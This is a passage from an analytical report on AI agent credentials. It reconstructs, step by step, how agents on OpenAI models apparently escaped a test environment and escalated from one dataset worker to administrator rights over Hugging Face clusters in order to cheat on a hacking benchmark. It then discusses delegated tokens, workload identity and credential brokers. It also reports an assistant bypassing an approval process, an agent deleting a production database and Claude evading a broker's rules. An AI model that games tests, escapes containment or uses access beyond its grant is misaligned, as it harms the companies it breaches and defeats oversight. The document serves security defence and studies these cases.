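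## Hugging Face: one worker's credentials lead to whole clusters

The agent at WorkOS copied data from a single application. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models got much further at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They started with one program that processes datasets and ended with administrator rights over whole groups of machines. The models had left OpenAI's test environment and were trying to solve ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's view that the intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test by stealing its solutions.

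Both companies published unusually detailed accounts. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, before the company knew whose agents were responsible. Its technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on 27 July, and OpenAI released its own technical report in late August. *Every credential was a read* (2026), by Delinea, which sells software for managing credentials, goes through the timeline one credential at a time and counts twelve steps. In ten of them the agents read something, and in the other two they created a token with material they had already read.

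### Credentials that users had left in public

The agents' first Hugging Face credentials belonged to users of the site. According to OpenAI, an agent found 14 of these credentials on 10 July in a public dataset on Hugging Face. It confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform, then posted the credentials on a message board the agents had improvised, where other agents could get them. The intruder began with no credentials for Hugging Face's internal systems, but Delinea's statement that it had no credential of any kind leaves out these user accounts.

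Exposed credentials are common on Hugging Face. Truffle Security found 221,303 working credentials for various services in 6,003 public datasets (Ayrey, 2026, *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*). OpenAI's agents had also used some of the exposed credentials on the site before July. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a researcher found that the agents took over two Hugging Face accounts and sent unusual files to Hugging Face's servers as early as 13 May, though there is no evidence that this led to a breach.

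The agents also found exposed credentials for other services. OpenAI (2026) reports four accounts on four services in connection with the July intrusion. The agents used one account to relay traffic and prepare their attacks, and another to store data. They only read from the other two, which played no part in the break-in.

A Hugging Face user's credential lets them manage models and datasets on the site but gives no access to the company's servers. However, those servers automatically process the datasets that users publish, so anyone who can publish a dataset can supply data for the servers to process.

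### The worker's own secrets

Programs called workers read these datasets. On 11 July, an agent published a dataset that exploited a flaw in the processing software and made a worker return its environment variables. These included AWS keys and a password for an internal database.

The worker needed these secrets for its ordinary job, to access cloud storage and a database of operational records about datasets. The agents could use them to access both. The database password had no expiry date, and the database accepted it from the agents that evening.

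The agents also shared credentials they found. According to OpenAI, they posted a credential from the production systems on their message board, and one agent used such a credential from the board to read ten rows of a protected dataset. Agents that share credentials can therefore use more of them than any one agent could find alone.

Delinea considers this first flaw more instructive than a second one, which let the agents run their own commands on the worker. The first had already exposed valuable credentials without the agents running any commands there, but they needed the second to go beyond the database and storage.

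### The service account and the machine beneath it

Hugging Face runs its workers on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across a group of machines called a cluster. By default, Kubernetes gives each program a service account token for communicating with the cluster's control system. The agents read the worker's token at 10:10 UTC on 11 July, which let them send requests to the control system with the worker's permissions.

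The machine running the worker had its own AWS role, which it used as a member of the cluster. The worker did not need that role, but it could request the role's temporary credentials from the metadata server, and so could the agents. The agents used these credentials to authenticate to the cluster as the machine.

The machine's identity gave little direct access. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models involved, tried the identity on another worker and could read information about that machine and the program running there. The cluster refused the agent's requests for wider listings and for stored secrets, according to OpenAI. A security team that tested the identity this way might reasonably have concluded that it was harmless.

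Another agent took an indirect route, using the machine's identity to ask the cluster for new tokens belonging to the storage driver, the software that connects programs to disks. The cluster issued tokens valid for 24 hours. The driver had permission to create programs anywhere in the cluster, and Hugging Face had no rule that rejected programs with full access to the machine they ran on. The agents created one and gained complete control of a machine at 19:53 UTC. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that they went on to occupy eleven machines.

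### A stored object with 136 keys

Kubernetes stores credentials for programs in records called secret objects. Between 20:23 and 21:32 UTC, the agents read the secret objects in the first cluster, including a production one that held 136 keys. According to Hugging Face's timeline, as Delinea quotes it, everything the agents did afterwards stemmed from this step. Most of the 136 keys have not been publicly identified, but two of them, a key to the company's private network and a credential for its other clusters, made most of the agents' later actions possible.

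Tailscale, whose software runs that network, describes the first as a reusable key for adding machines that run automated tests. The agents used it to add 181 devices of their own. Because the key labelled each device as a test machine, the network's rules let it into the internal networks used for testing. From there, the agents could reach the system that linked the network to the company's source code. OpenAI writes that access to the network got them past the protections around the code, and that they downloaded four private repositories during the intrusion.

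The cluster's secrets also included a signing key that Hugging Face used to issue short-lived identity tokens. Anyone who holds such a key can issue valid tokens, so cancelling one stolen token achieves little. Delinea, relying on the July timeline, reports that the agents had used forged tokens to read only their own private datasets. OpenAI later described a more serious case, in which an agent used a forged token to download a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account. The file belonged to CyberGym, another test of hacking ability.

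Storing many keys together is convenient because the company has only one record to maintain and protect. But Kubernetes grants permission to read only a whole secret object, not individual keys within it. A program that needs one key from an object of 136 can therefore read the other 135, and so can anyone who takes over that program. If ten programs each need a different key from the object, a thief can get all 136 by taking over any one of them.

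Splitting the object into 136 smaller ones would help against a thief who has taken over one of those programs. It would have helped less at Hugging Face, where the agents could read many of the cluster's secret objects, unless the company had also ensured that no single identity could read them all. Tailscale says security teams used to treat a large store of readable keys as a low-priority problem, and argues that they no longer can because agents now look for such stores.

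### One connector credential for many clusters

The other important key in the object belonged to an access broker, a service that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters from one place. Each cluster is linked to the broker by a connector. Hugging Face had given the connectors one shared credential and put their identity in a Kubernetes group with unrestricted administrator rights. The company acknowledged this mistake in its timeline.

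The agents used the credential at 22:43 UTC and had administrator rights on two clusters within a second. According to Delinea, the same rights existed on most of the other clusters, and the agents reached most of those too. The broker also gave them a list of every cluster it served, with the address of each.

OpenAI's report is less clear about how far this went. Its figure of about 54 destinations is the number listed in the catalogue, not the number the agents entered. Its summary mentions administrator-level access to one connected cluster and the creation of a powerful program in another, but a later passage refers to administrative access across multiple clusters. Both companies agree that the agents got beyond the first cluster within about 13 hours of first running commands on a worker.

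Because every cluster shared the credential, Hugging Face could not limit it to what one cluster needed. Delinea points out that the company also could not tell which cluster had used it. Replacing it would affect all the clusters at once, which gives a company a reason to delay. A copy was also in the object with 135 other keys, so the safety of every cluster depended on who could read that object in one cluster.

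### How the reach grew

Reach, as defined earlier, includes any further credentials a holder can find along the way. The worker's starting set *C*₀ contains the secrets in its environment, its service account token and the machine's temporary credentials, which the worker could request at any time.

In the first round, the worker's credentials gave the agents access to the database, the cloud storage and the cluster's control system, and the agents found the storage driver's tokens. In the second, they got into the machines and the cluster's secret objects, which contained the 136 keys and the signing key. In the third, they used those keys to get into the private network and other clusters, and they kept finding credentials, including some for several cloud environments and the company's messaging platform. They stopped on 13 July because Hugging Face cut off their access, so nobody knows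 how many more rounds would have followed.

Hugging Face probably intended the worker to have access to a database and some storage. The rest of its access came from permissions that Hugging Face had given to the machine, the storage driver and the connectors. The table shows what would have happened if a single link had been removed and the agents had otherwise followed the path Hugging Face described.

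| Link removed | What the agents would have lost | What they would have kept |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets in the worker's environment | The internal database and the worker's cloud storage | Everything they reached through the machine |
| The worker's access to the machine's credentials | The driver's tokens, control of the machines, the 136 keys and everything those keys opened | The database, the storage and the worker's own service account |
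| The private network key | The 181 devices and their route towards the source code | Administrator rights on other clusters |
| The connector's rights on other clusters | Most of the other clusters | The first cluster, the other 135 keys and the private network |

Cutting the link in the second row removes the most. Delinea also singles out this link and notes that cutting it takes only a configuration change. Hugging Face has since blocked all programs in its clusters from accessing the metadata server.

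One reason to be cautious about this answer is that it's unclear which token an agent used to read the connector's credential. OpenAI writes that it was a worker's service account token. If that was the worker's original token, blocking the machine's credentials would not have protected the other clusters. But OpenAI may mean one of the tokens that the agents had requested for the storage driver, which would agree with Hugging Face's account.

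The agents might also have found another path. They first tried to make the worker fetch the machine's credentials from the metadata server, but a list of permitted addresses stopped them. They then had it read local files, which the list did not cover. Reach includes every path, so cutting a link in the known one may leave others open. Limiting the connector's rights would have protected fewer resources in this case, but it would have kept the other clusters safe however the agents got the credential.

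### What the agents did and did not take

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the attack, reports 17,613 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. Almost 44% occurred on 11 July, the day the agents got from the worker to the other clusters. Most of the actions failed or led nowhere, according to Fortune (2026). Delinea calculates that only 271 actions belonged to the phases in which the agents moved through internal systems.

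The total came from many agents working at once. METR found that about 700 took part directly in the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

The agents read one internal database, whose password they had found in the worker's environment. Hugging Face found no sign that they changed it or copied it in bulk. The only customer content they obtained was five datasets of solutions to ExploitGym and CyberGym challenges, although they also read records of users' searches on the dataset server.

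They gained permission to change the company's source code. OpenAI reports that they modified a private repository and opened a draft pull request, which started an automated test job. Nobody merged the change, and no altered software reached users. Hugging Face checked its published packages and container images and found them as expected.

Permissions that Hugging Face had set more carefully prevented some of the damage. Its systems refused 84 operations against its credential store and cluster keys, and the machine's role blocked every change the agents tried to make to cloud resources. The agents never reached the site's main production database because it accepted connections only from certain addresses. These limits worked without anyone noticing the attack, which mattered because Hugging Face's monitoring had detected it but failed to alert the staff on call.

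The agents' goal also limited the damage. They were looking for the answers to a test, and they marked their destructive cloud requests as trial runs, which check whether an action would be allowed without carrying it out. A thief with the same credentials might have looked for customer data to sell, so what the agents took is a poor measure of what they could reach.

The scale of the cleanup depended more on what the stolen credentials could reach than on what was taken. Hugging Face replaced every credential its infrastructure used, even on clusters the agents had never entered, and rebuilt a core cluster as a precaution. Delinea argues that companies with long-lived, shared keys have little choice but to respond this broadly, because they cannot prove where someone has used the keys.

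### An ordinary program and an AI intruder

The intruders were AI agents, and the program they took over was an ordinary worker. Nobody hijacked an agent belonging to Hugging Face, so the incident doesn't show how easily an attacker can take control of one.

The intrusion is evidence of what an attacker would gain by taking over an agent, because whoever controls a process can use its credentials. The worker's token gave the same access before and after the intrusion. If Hugging Face had run a coding agent in the worker's place, with the same environment variables, service account and machine, anyone who took full control of that agent would have started with the same credentials. GitGuardian makes the same comparison and warns that the same thing could happen to an agent with a permanent, broad token, only with a different trigger.

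The comparison is imperfect. An attacker who steers an agent through hidden instructions has less control than one who runs commands on a worker, because the model may refuse or misunderstand the instructions and the agent's tools may not allow every request. Such an attacker could get at most the access the worker had. But the intruders needed a software flaw to make the worker run their commands, while a coding agent runs commands as part of its job. A coding agent on a developer's computer may also start with more credentials than a worker that only processes datasets.

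### Could a skilled person have done the same?

Several commentators object that little about the attack was new. Akamai's *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner* lists the attack's main steps and concludes that none of them would have surprised anyone in a security test in 2015. Even Delinea, which emphasises the agents' speed, accepts that a person could have used the same excessive permissions. According to Willison (2026), Hugging Face also thinks a human attacker could have found and used the same flaws.

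Hugging Face replies that agents can test many more paths and replace a failed one much faster. Delinea adds that the hard part of such an attack was always finding the few weaknesses, out of thousands of possibilities, that connect across systems run by different teams.

Assuming a person needs five minutes for each action, the 271 actions in Hugging Face's internal systems would take about 23 hours, or a few days' work for someone who already knows the way. All 17,613 of the agents' actions, which include work outside Hugging Face such as setting up their own communications, would take about 1,470 hours, or 37 working weeks. These are rough estimates, and an experienced attacker would skip many of the attempts that failed. Nobody has set a human team the same task on the same systems, so the real difference is unknown.

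The objection is therefore right about the individual steps, and it supports the case for ordinary repairs, since a narrower connector credential would have stopped a person too. But that doesn't mean the risk is unchanged. A company may have tolerated the storage driver's broad permissions because an attacker would first have had to find a flaw in the worker and then obtain the machine's identity. That makes sense only if few attackers will spend weeks looking for such a combination. Criminals now use agents too, and with an agent, a search with thousands of failures may take only a weekend.

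## Proposal: give each agent its own identity and limited tokens

An agent that runs on a developer's token or a shared service account is hard to limit and hard to trace, as was the credential that Hugging Face's connectors shared. One proposed remedy is to give each agent its own identity and, for each task, a short-lived token that permits only what the task needs.

### Impersonation and delegation

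*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), an internet standard since 2020 also known as RFC 8693, distinguishes two ways for a program to act for a user. In impersonation, the program receives a token that identifies only the user, so the service that accepts the token can't tell the two apart. In delegation, the program keeps its own identity, and the token names both the program and the user.

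An agent that uses a developer's API key or browser session impersonates the developer with all of her access. But an impersonation token can also be limited to a few actions, expire within minutes or work only once. An agent impersonating a user on one staging server may therefore be safer than an agent with a delegated token for all of production.

Delegation identifies the agent as well as the user. After an incident, investigators can see from the log that Alice's coding agent made a request, not just that it came from Alice's account. The service can also apply different rules to each, such as letting Alice delete a database but refusing the same request from her agent. An administrator can cancel the agent's access without locking Alice out.

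### How a token exchange works

Suppose Alice asks a coding agent to find out why the staging copy of a website will not start. The agent needs access to the hosting company's API, and its software gets a token for that API in three steps.

1. The agent's software sends a request to the authorisation server, the program that issues tokens. It presents a subject token, which represents Alice, and an actor token, which represents the agent. It also names the service where it wants to use the new token and the scope it wants. Normally it proves its own identity to the server as well.

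2. The authorisation server validates both tokens and checks whether this agent may act for Alice. Her token can contain a field called "may_act", which names the party she allows to do so. Safewhere's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the documentation for one login product, describes comparing that field with the program making the request or with the actor token. The server also looks up its policy for the requested service, and can refuse.

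3. If everything is in order, the server issues a new token and normally states how long it lasts. If it has granted a different scope from the one requested, it has to say so. It usually issues no refresh token, so the agent has to return when the token expires. In the example that Jones and colleagues give, the new token is valid for one minute.

The standard leaves several decisions to whoever runs the server. The actor token is optional, and even when the server receives one, it may issue a token that names only Alice. The server may also accept requests from programs that have not proved their identity, which lets anyone who steals a subject token exchange it for other tokens.

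An agent that requests one token for several services can get broader access than it needs, because every requested scope applies at every requested service. For example, if it requests a single token to read from the code repository and write to the staging server, it is requesting permission to read and write at both. The agent can avoid this by requesting a separate token for each service.

The exchange also leaves the original token valid. If Alice's subject token gives broad access and the agent can still read it, the agent can use it instead of the narrow one. A company can prevent this by making the subject token work only at the authorisation server, or by keeping it where the agent cannot get it. Cancelling the subject token later does not necessarily cancel the tokens issued from it. These may keep working until they expire, which is a much greater risk if they last a day rather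 than fifteen minutes.

### What the token contains

The new token for Alice's agent might contain these fields (the values are invented):

```json
{
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": { "sub": "coding-agent-7" },
  "aud": "hosting-api",
  "scope": "staging:read staging:restart",
  "exp": 1796120100
}
```

The "sub" (subject) field identifies the user whose authority the agent is using, and "act" identifies the actor, here the agent. Without "act", this would be an impersonation token. The "aud" (audience) field identifies the service that should accept the token; any other service should reject it. The "scope" field lists the permitted actions in terms that the hosting company defines. This agent may read staging's settings and logs and restart it, but may not delete anything. The "exp" field gives the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 10:15 UTC on 1 December 2026. If the server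 issued the token at 10:00, the agent has fifteen minutes to use it. A real token would also name its issuer and carry a signature that lets a service detect changes to the fields.

These limits work only if the hosting company's server checks them on every request. The token is also usually a bearer credential, so anyone with a copy can use it until 10:15. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 article by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends adding proof of possession, for example with DPoP, which ties the token to a private key. A thief who finds the token in a log cannot use it without the key, but an intruder who controls the agent's process can probably use both.

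### Proving identity without a stored secret

The agent's software has to prove its identity to the authorisation server. If it uses a permanent password stored in a file, an infostealer can take the password and request tokens itself. Workload identity avoids the stored password by identifying a running program from facts about it that other software can check.

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists SPIFFE as one option for agents. SPIFFE is a framework for issuing cryptographic identities to programs, and SPIRE is software that implements it. A company runs a central SPIRE server and a small helper program on each machine. The helper first proves to the server which machine it is on, for example with a document signed by the cloud provider.

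When the agent starts, its software requests an identity from the helper over a local connection, without a password. The helper checks with the operating system which process is making the request, which account it runs under and, if necessary, which program file or container it comes from. If these details match an entry that the company has registered, the helper gives the process a private key and a short-lived certificate with the agent's name. The helper replaces both before the certificate expires, so nobody has to save a permanent secret.

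SPIRE gives an identity only to a process that matches the registered description, while the metadata server at Hugging Face gave the machine's identity to any program that could reach it. However, an attacker who takes over a process with a SPIRE identity gets that identity, and one who controls the whole machine can probably get the identity of every program registered there.

Workload identity works better for agents on servers than for those on developers' laptops, which were the majority in Token Security's data. A local agent usually runs under the developer's account, along with her browser and any malware she has installed by mistake, so the account name does not distinguish them. NIST suggests running local agents in a sandbox, such as a tightly controlled container, which would also give the helper something distinctive to check.

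### Letting the company's login system decide

An agent often needs data from another company's application. Under ordinary OAuth, the user approves the connection, and at Vercel one employee apparently approved everything Context.ai requested. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), usually called ID-JAG, proposes moving this decision from the user to the system that employees already use to log in to their work applications.

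Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant to look something up in the company's wiki. She has logged in to the assistant through the company's login system, which gave the assistant a signed statement of who she is. The assistant sends this statement back to the login system in a token exchange and requests access to the wiki. If company policy allows this, the login system issues a signed grant addressed to the wiki's authorisation server. That server already trusts the login system, because employees log in to the wiki through it, so it accepts the grant and issues an access token.

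The employee does not have to judge a list of permissions, and the company has a central record of which assistants can reach which applications. Vercel could have used such a policy to refuse Context.ai or limit its access, but only if it had also blocked the ordinary route, which let an employee click "Allow All". The assistant's supplier still holds an access token, and a thief who breaks into the supplier's systems can use it until it expires.

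ID-JAG is not yet a finished standard. The fourth working-group revision appeared on 21 May 2026, and Parecki (2026) wrote that it included feedback from several developers already building parts of the system. According to rohitraj.tech's *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (2026), MCP's Enterprise-Managed Authorization option, released on 18 June, uses ID-JAG to let a login system grant access to every approved MCP server when the user logs in.

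### What MCP requires

The specification dated 28 July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026), requires the agent's software to name the MCP server it wants a token for, both when it asks for authorisation and when it requests the token. The MCP server must then check that each token it receives was issued for it. These rules stop someone from using a token meant for one server at another, but the authorisation server has to support naming the target server.

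The specification also forbids token passthrough, in which an MCP server forwards the token it received to the service behind it. Suppose an agent connects to an MCP server for a company's ticketing system. Forwarding the agent's token would be the simplest design, but the ticketing system would then have to accept a token that wasn't issued for it. If several services did that, an attacker could steal a token from one and use it on the others. The ticketing system might also be unable to distinguish requests that came through the MCP server from those the agent sent directly.

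The MCP server therefore needs a separate token for the ticketing system, which it could get by token exchange. But in May, tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026) pointed out that the specification left this step to each developer, and that a request for explicit support was open on the project's website. An MCP server can check every incoming token correctly and still use a permanent API key for the service behind it, as many of the servers in Skverer's study did.

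The rules also leave out many servers. The draft of the Model Context Protocol available in May made authorisation optional. It recommended that servers running on the user's own computer and communicating through the program's standard input and output inherit credentials from the environment instead.

### What governments ask for

In a concept paper by Booth and colleagues, open for comment from 5 February to 2 April 2026, NIST asks how an agent should prove its authority for a particular action and how a company can tie that action to a person's approval. It also asks how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. The proposed project covers agents inside companies and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for later.

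Six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US set out their advice in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published on 1 May 2026. They tell organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. They also advise limiting permissions to "the exact resources, operations and timeframes needed", as quoted in Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents*. According to Enterprise Security Tech, they want companies to treat every agent as a distinct identity.

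The agencies warn against checking permissions only when an agent starts, because an attacker can exploit an outdated approval. A token that expires after fifteen minutes reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. If an administrator withdraws the agent's permission after five minutes, a service that relies only on the token's contents will still accept the token for another ten minutes.

US agencies have published more since then:

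- On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* describes them as guidance for federal agencies and cloud providers that emphasises verifying tokens, managing them from issue to expiry, and continuous monitoring.
- On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten practices for organisations that train or test agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that these include least-privilege access and controls designed on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations.
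- On 27 October, NIST published ten design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, an agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. It should also leave a record that it cannot alter.

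Zuplo, which sells software for managing APIs, notes that neither the concept paper nor the May guidance is binding on most companies, though it expects customers' security reviews to ask for similar controls. NIST acknowledges that existing standards and technology do not yet fully satisfy all ten principles. It plans to publish a practice guide with worked examples, but in November NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's web page, still listed it as soliciting comments. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which US federal agencies now have to use for AI.)

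### PocketOS with a fifteen-minute token

The table shows how Railway would have answered the agent's requests if PocketOS had given the agent a token like Alice's, limited to staging and valid for fifteen minutes, and if Railway had accepted such tokens.

| Request | Result | Deciding factor |
|---|---|---|
| Read staging's settings or restart it | Allowed | Scope includes both |
| Delete the production volume | Refused | Scope covers only staging |
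| Delete staging's copy of the volume | Refused, unless PocketOS had added deletion to the scope | Scope lists only reading and restarting |
| Any request after fifteen minutes | Refused | Token has expired |
| Delete the production volume with the old account token | Allowed | The new limits do not apply to the old token |

The second row shows the request that destroyed the database. The time limit would not have prevented the deletion, because it took only nine seconds. The token's scope would have blocked the request if Railway had checked it against everything the request affected. The agent's request named a volume but no environment. If Railway had confirmed only that the volume existed in staging and then deleted every copy, the narrow token would have made no difference.

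The last row shows the most serious weakness in this replay. If Railway had refused the request, the agent might again have searched for another token. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may look for forgotten credentials to get around those limits. PocketOS would therefore have had to cancel the account token as well as issue the narrow one.

Short token lifetimes would have helped. If PocketOS had used a fifteen-minute token each time it changed a domain, the file would have contained only an expired token when the agent opened it.

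Unlike an ordinary Railway project token limited to staging, the delegated token expires automatically, limits the agent's operations, and produces a log entry that names the agent. Neither token protects data that the agent has permission to delete. To protect that data, specialists at AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, recommend keeping unchangeable backups in storage that the agent's credentials cannot reach, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026).

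### An agent with its own identity can still be a confused deputy

Giving an agent its own identity does not make it harder to deceive. Whether delegation helps depends on whose authority the agent is using when it is deceived.

The May guidance describes an agent that installs software updates and can write to files throughout a company's computers. An employee outside the IT department asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because it has permission to, even though the employee does not. Tymshare's compiler failed in the same way. Delegation can prevent this by requiring the agent to present a token that names the employee, so that the system holding the logs can check whether that employee is allowed to delete them.

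Delegation protects much less against instructions hidden in a document. A delegated token would have stopped Invariant Labs' GitHub attack only if it excluded the private repositories, because the user named in the token was entitled to read them.

Supporters of the proposal accept this. NIST says that stopping a confused deputy takes delegation and least privilege, together with access decisions made by fixed rules outside the model. AWS and SANS also advise that no single agent should combine the three things that made the GitHub attack possible: private data, strangers' text and a way to send information out. Some tasks need all three, such as answering a public bug report by studying private code. For those tasks, a company can narrow what the agent reads and check what it posts, but limiting the token alone won't remove the risk.

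### Tasks are hard to foresee

A token has to list its permissions before the agent does the work. If the list is too short, the agent fails and somebody adds permissions. After enough failures, the agent has the same broad access as before, but under its own identity. In the May guidance's example of how this happens, a company gives a procurement agent access to its finances, email and contracts to avoid friction, and reviews the permissions only when it first deploys the agent.

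Short-lived tokens at least make any growth in an agent's permissions temporary. An agent can start with permission to read and request a second token if it needs to change something. The authorisation server can approve harmless additions by rule and refer the rest to a person. The extra permission expires when the task ends, whereas a permission added to a service account stays until somebody removes it.

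Permissions can also be much more specific than a traditional scope. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of an assistant meant to file access requests for employees. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself. The article proposes recording the agent, the user's account, the dashboard and the one permitted action, which is to submit a request for viewing access. The system accepts that action once, and the permission expires if unused. Rich Authorization Requests, an existing OAuth extension, lets a program ask for permission to perform one action on one resource.

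Such precise permissions require more decisions. Asking a person each time is a weak safeguard, as NIST also warns, so the article reserves the strictest approvals, such as a tap on a passkey, for risky actions. Rules can replace many of the other approvals, but somebody has to write them for each kind of task. This is manageable for an assistant that files access requests, but much harder for a coding agent whose next task could involve any part of a company's systems. For such agents, a company will probably have to accept somewhat broader tokens and rely more on their short lifetimes.

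### Chains of agents and separate companies

WorkOS, which sells login services, writes that current OAuth handles delegation well when one agent acts for one user, but that problems begin when one agent starts a second, which then calls a third.

A token can record such a chain by placing one "act" field inside another. Under the standard, however, services should base their decisions only on the user and the agent currently acting, and treat earlier agents as information. A service therefore can't rely on the recorded chain to limit the last agent. Instead, the authorisation server has to pass on the same permissions or fewer at each exchange, which the standard leaves to the server's policy. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development that is meant to help reduce permissions along a chain.

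Products also differ in how they describe agents. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, argues that existing standards provide the "act" field but no consistent way to use it across several kinds of token, so companies use their own conventions. He proposes common rules, including a way to mark what type of actor a token names. His 30 April draft is an individual proposal that no standards group has adopted.

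Separate companies also have no reason to trust tokens from each other's servers. An MCP connection can involve several systems and organisations (Tabata, 2026, *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*). *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Campbell and Parecki, 2026) proposes a two-stage solution. The agent's software gets a signed grant from its own company's authorisation server, then exchanges it at the other company's server for a token that works there. The second company keeps control over what it issues, but its server must already trust the first company's server. ID-JAG avoids part of the work of setting up this trust because both applications use the same login system, but somebody still has to set it up between companies with no existing relationship.

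### Services that accept only broad keys

A limited token from an authorisation server works only if the service accepts it and enforces its limits. Many services accept only an API key, which NIST describes as giving broad access with no way to set finer limits for an agent. Even Railway's narrower tokens apparently could not be limited to specific operations.

Customers can choose services that offer better tokens, and large customers can demand them from their existing suppliers. That takes time, and a small company such as PocketOS has little influence over its suppliers. Until a service changes, its customer can place a broker between the agent and the service. The broker checks the user, agent, scope and expiry in the agent's delegated token, then uses the broad key to make the permitted request. The service's log still shows only the key, so the customer has to record which agent did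 what. The broad key still exists, so the agent must have no way to read it.

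## Proposal: keep the secret out of the agent's hands

Even when a service accepts only a broad, permanent key, a company can keep that key away from the agent. The most common way is to use a credential broker, which adds the key to the agent's requests. Another is to store the key in hardware from which it cannot be exported. Either can prevent a thief from getting the key through the agent, but neither prevents a thief who controls the agent from misusing the key through the broker or hardware. Both therefore need limits on what the agent may do and for how long.

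### How a broker handles a request

OpenClaw now includes a broker, which is off by default. OpenClaw's *Shared secret store and egress proxy* describes how it works. If an agent needs to call OpenAI's API, the steps are:

1. A person types the key into the broker's store and names the hosts that may receive it, here only api.openai.com.
2. When the agent runs a command, OpenClaw puts a placeholder in the environment variable that would normally contain the key. No outside service accepts the placeholder. OpenClaw also gives the command a random password for the broker.
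3. The command sends its request, with the placeholder in it, to the broker. The broker checks the password and whether the destination is a permitted host for that key, and refuses the request if either check fails.
4. The broker replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request. When the command ends, the command's password stops working.

HTTPS encryption normally stops a program in the middle from changing a request, so the agent's software has to trust a certificate that the broker issues. The broker can then decrypt the request, insert the key and encrypt it again for the service.

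A broker on the user's computer protects the key better from the agent than from malware. According to *Manage credentials*, Docker's broker keeps keys in the operating system's protected store, outside the container where the agent works. On Linux machines without such a store, it saves them in an ordinary file, which an infostealer running under the user's account could copy.

### What the broker has to check

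The broker must verify which agent sent each request, or anyone who can reach it can use its keys. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a broker of about 160 lines of Python that checks each token's signature and permissions, whether it has been revoked, and whether the right agent sent it. In a test, the broker blocked all four attacks, including a confused deputy and a stolen token, and all four succeeded without it. Four attacks are too few to show how well it would block others.

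The broker also needs to check the destination, because an attacker may tell the agent to send its key to a fraudulent server. According to Anthropic's *security and data*, the broker for Claude in Slack adds a credential if a rule allows one for that destination, forwards the request without a credential if the company has only approved the host, and blocks all other requests.

Checking the address isn't enough if the service itself can publish data. Haulos's *Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access* describes this problem in Airut, a system for giving Claude Code tasks by email or Slack. Airut's broker hid the real GitHub token and limited requests to certain repositories by checking each request's web address. Haulos had Claude try to break out every night, and it eventually found a way through GraphQL, a GitHub interface where every request goes to the same address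 and the command is in the body.

Claude used GraphQL to open an issue in a public repository, which the address rules should have prevented. GitHub lets any valid token open issues in public repositories, so a hijacked agent could have published private code there. Blocking GraphQL would have broken GitHub's command-line tool, so Haulos instead made the broker read each request's body, reject requests for other repositories and, where needed, allow only listed commands. Haulos warns that such rules cost money to maintain and that the extra code may contain bugs an attacker can use.

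The reply can also expose a key, for example if an error message repeats the original request. For some types of secret, Docker searches replies for the key and masks it, but acknowledges that this can't catch every form the key might take in a reply.

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, the company Corvic AI tested its own broker, which passed all 16 security checks. A GitHub request succeeded, although the key was absent from the agent's environment variables, the files tested and the replies of three services that repeat whatever they receive. Another connection failed because the broker put the key in a header and the service expected it in the web address. That mistake exposed nothing, but the agent couldn't do its work.

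Corvic's researchers also rated the risk of eight threats on a scale up to 25. With the broker, their rating for a key pasted into a chat fell from 25 to 4, but their rating for an over-privileged connection fell only from 20 to 15. These ratings are expert judgements, but the difference makes sense because hiding a key does not change what it permits.

### The broker as a target

A broker collects keys in one place, which makes it attractive to attackers for the same reason a LiteLLM gateway is. On 16 October 2026, attackers broke into OpenCode Console, which manages users' keys for AI providers. Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026) reports that affected users saw charges from hundreds of dollars to more than $1,000. OpenCode has not disclosed how the attackers got in.

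Someone who breaks into a broker may also be able to control the agents that use it. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that a server that adds model providers' keys to requests sees every prompt, reply and tool call in plain text. The agent can't tell whether the server has changed a reply. An intruder could therefore insert a command into a reply to a coding agent, which would run it with the developer's access. Giving each team its own broker would limit the damage from one break-in, but the company would have more brokers to maintain.

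### Keys that never leave the hardware

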